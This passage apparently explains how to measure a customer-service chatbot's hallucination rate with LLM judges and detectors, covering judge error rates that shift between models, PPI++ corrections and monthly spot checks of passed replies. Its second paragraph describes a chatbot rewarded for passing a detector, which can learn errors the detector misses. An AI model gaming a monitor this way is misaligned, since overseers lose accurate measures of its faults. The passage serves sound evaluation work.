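Keeping the old error rates when the chatbot changes saves the expense of new labels, but it can badly distort the results. In one of Fiedler's tests, two judges graded answers to biology questions by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind because that judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

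The problem is worse if the shop trains its chatbot to pass the detector, as Gao and colleagues did. They rewarded their customer-service model for replies that the detector passed, and their benchmark used the same kind of detection to measure its hallucination rate. Training a chatbot this way can teach it to make errors that the detector misses, so the shop would need new human labels afterwards. In live tests, the share of issues that their model resolved rose by 23.7% on average, which is good evidence for the chatbot as a whole but doesn't measure its hallucinations separately.

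Some changes are not deliberate, such as customers asking about a new product. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that a fixed test set catches known failures, while monitoring live replies can reveal new ones. The shop will read its flagged replies anyway, so the monitoring has to include replies that the detector passed. In the fake-citation study, one group of citations skipped the judge because an earlier check had accepted them as real. When the author examined 20 of these by hand, only 12 verdicts were correct.

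With the lenient detector, about 0.7% of passed replies are faulty. If the shop reads 300 random passed replies each month, it should find about two faulty ones. Finding six or more would be a good reason to label a new test set. If it finds none, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.
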